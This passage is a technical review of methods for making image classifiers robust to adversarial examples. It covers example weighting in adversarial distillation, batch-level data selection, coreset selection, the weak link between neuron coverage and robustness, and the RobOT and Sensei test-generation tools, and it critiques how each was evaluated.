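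Fakorede and colleagues report consistent improvements over earlier weighting methods under several strong attacks, including AutoAttack. However, ordinary adversarial training also beats GAIRAT and MAIL-AT under AutoAttack, so beating them is weak evidence that a new weighting method helps. The method must also do better than equal weights with the same loss function and similar clean accuracy to show that the weighting itself has a benefit.

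Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, use a second network to weight training examples. In adversarial distillation, a small student network learns to match the outputs of a larger, robust teacher on adversarial examples made against the student. A more robust teacher often fails to produce a more robust student. The table gives four of their CIFAR-10 results with a ResNet-18 student. Transferable examples are adversarial examples made against the student that also work against the teacher. The last column shows how much the student's accuracy under 20-step PGD falls from its best checkpoint to the end of training.

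| Teacher's AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Student's AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Share of transferable examples | Student's drop by the end of training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56.94 | 52.21 | 0.981 | 0.15 |
| 63.38 | 41.08 | 0.149 | 7.01 |
| 64.20 | 50.94 | 0.677 | 0.20 |
| 73.71 | 44.07 | 0.199 | 5.44 |

The student of the most robust teacher is 8 points less robust than the student of the weakest teacher. Lee and Chung chose these teachers to illustrate success and failure, so the table can't show how often this happens. They attribute the failures to the teacher's confidence. When an attack on the student doesn't work on the teacher, the teacher's answer is close to a plain label, so the student loses the regularising effect of softer answers and overfits.

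Lee and Chung's method gives less weight to examples that don't transfer. It therefore gives more weight to images that are vulnerable on both networks, because the teacher's outputs on them are more useful rather than because they lie near the student's boundary. Lee and Chung report higher accuracy under AutoAttack than earlier distillation methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, without additional computation. This supports weighting examples in distillation, where the student learns from a trained teacher, but not weighting them by step count or margin in ordinary adversarial training.

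### Selecting images after the attack saves little

Another option is to leave easy images out of the update rather than give them a small weight. Mendonça, Maroto and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training with informed data selection*, do this within each batch. They make an adversarial example from every image, pass both the unchanged and the attacked versions through the network, and rank them together by cross-entropy loss. They use only the half with the highest loss in the backward pass that updates the network's weights.

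On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, training on a selected half of each batch gave about the same accuracy under PGD as training on the whole batch, and slightly higher accuracy on unchanged images. Selecting images this way also gave higher accuracy than choosing them at random, mostly on unchanged images. The selection contained more adversarial examples early in training and more unchanged images later. Mendonça and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, so the claim of equal robustness depends on the attack used in training.

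Selection cut total training time by only 2.1%, from 20,200 to 19,771 seconds, because it happens after the attack. For each image, the 20 PGD steps take 20 forward and 20 backward passes, and the update takes two more of each for the unchanged and attacked versions. Leaving half of these versions out of the update's backward pass saves one of the 44 passes, or 2.3%, which is close to the measured saving.

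Saving more time requires choosing the images before attacking them. Raina and Gales's detector ranks images in advance, though its labels come from attacks on other networks. Mendonça and colleagues also timed an earlier method that ranks images by how stably a network learns them. That method took 39,971 seconds, nearly twice as long as using all the images, because it must first train a network to obtain the ranking.

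### Coresets: a subset that represents the whole

Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2023), in *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training*, instead select a coreset, a small subset of images that can stand in for the full dataset. They look for a subset whose gradient is as close as possible to the gradient over all the training images, and then run adversarial training on that subset alone.

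Suppose four images have weight gradients of (2, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1). Their average is (1, 0.5). One image of each type gives the same average, so the network would get the same update from half the images. Choosing the two images with the largest gradients instead gives an average of (2, 0), which ignores the second direction. A coreset therefore needs a mixture of images, including some that the network already handles well.

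Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that the better the subset's gradient approximates the full gradient, the more closely training converges. In their experiments, adversarial training ran two to three times faster, with a slight loss of clean and robust accuracy. The method also works with TRADES and other variants of adversarial training. It saves much more time than selecting images within a batch, because most of the images need no attack between selections. It doesn't help anyone who needs the highest robust accuracy. A developer with a fixed amount of compute should compare it with training on all the images for fewer epochs.

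### Choosing images by neuron coverage

Software engineers treat the same problem as a form of testing, in which an adversarial example is a test case that reveals a fault. They retrain the network on the test cases they find. Many decided which test cases to generate using neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test input activates. They hoped that retraining on inputs that raise coverage would make the network more robust.

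Dong, Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 LeNet, VGG, ResNet and GoogLeNet networks, 14 on MNIST and 11 on CIFAR-10. They attacked each one with FGSM, C&W and JSMA, which changes a limited number of influential pixels. Then they retrained each network three times, each time adding the adversarial examples from one attack to the original training images, for a total of 100 networks. For each network, they computed eight coverage criteria and two robustness scores, CLEVER and a Lipschitz constant derived from the weights. The experiment took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

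The significant Kendall's tau values between neuron coverage and CLEVER were slightly negative, between −0.16 and −0.29. Networks whose test sets gained more coverage did not gain more robustness from retraining, and for one criterion on CIFAR-10 they gained less.

Other correlations changed with the dataset. CLEVER scores rose more when retraining preserved more of the original network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, but not on MNIST. Properties of the adversarial examples, such as how confidently they fooled the network, correlated with the change in CLEVER scores on MNIST but mostly not on CIFAR-10. GoogLeNet often went against the other network families. Dong and colleagues suggest that its wider layers may be responsible and that testing methods may have to suit the architecture.

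The study compares coverage with other estimates, not with accuracy under a strong attack. Gradient masking can inflate CLEVER, and Dong and colleagues computed it from only 50 images with reduced sampling for GoogLeNet networks. The low correlations could therefore partly reflect errors in CLEVER. The retraining also used adversarial examples generated once against the original network, whereas adversarial training generates new ones at every update.

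### RobOT and Sensei

*RobOT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) replaces coverage with a measure called first-order loss. For an L∞ budget ε, an original image x₀ and a changed image x, it is

ε·||g||₁ − (x − x₀)·g,

where g is the gradient of the loss at x. It estimates how much further the loss could rise within the budget. If g is (0.5, −1.5) and ε is 0.1, the value at the original image is 0.2. Raising the first pixel by 0.1 reduces it to 0.15 if the gradient stays the same, and also lowering the second pixel by 0.1 reduces it to zero.

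A low first-order loss means that the search has nearly converged, at least according to the gradient. RobOT retrains on test cases with both high and low values, so that the network learns from weak and strong adversarial examples. It reports that retraining increased adversarial robustness by 67%, more than a competing way of choosing test cases did. However, it measured robustness with FGSM and PGD, which overstated GAIRAT's robustness. First-order loss is also zero wherever the gradient is zero, so under gradient masking a failed search can appear to have converged.

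Sensei, introduced in *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Saha and colleagues, 2020), trains networks to be robust to natural variations such as rotations and changes in brightness. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines candidates, to search for the variation of each training image that gives the highest loss, then trains the network on that variation. A selective version skips images that the network already handles robustly, such as those with a loss below a threshold.

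Across 15 networks and five datasets, Sensei improved accuracy on varied images by 5.5% on average over the best earlier method. Its selective form also cut training time by 25% on average while improving robust accuracy. These benefits apply only to natural variations, not to adversarial examples within a small budget. The selective form's time saving is about twelve times that of Mendonça and colleagues' method because it skips the search for a harmful variation as well as part of the update.
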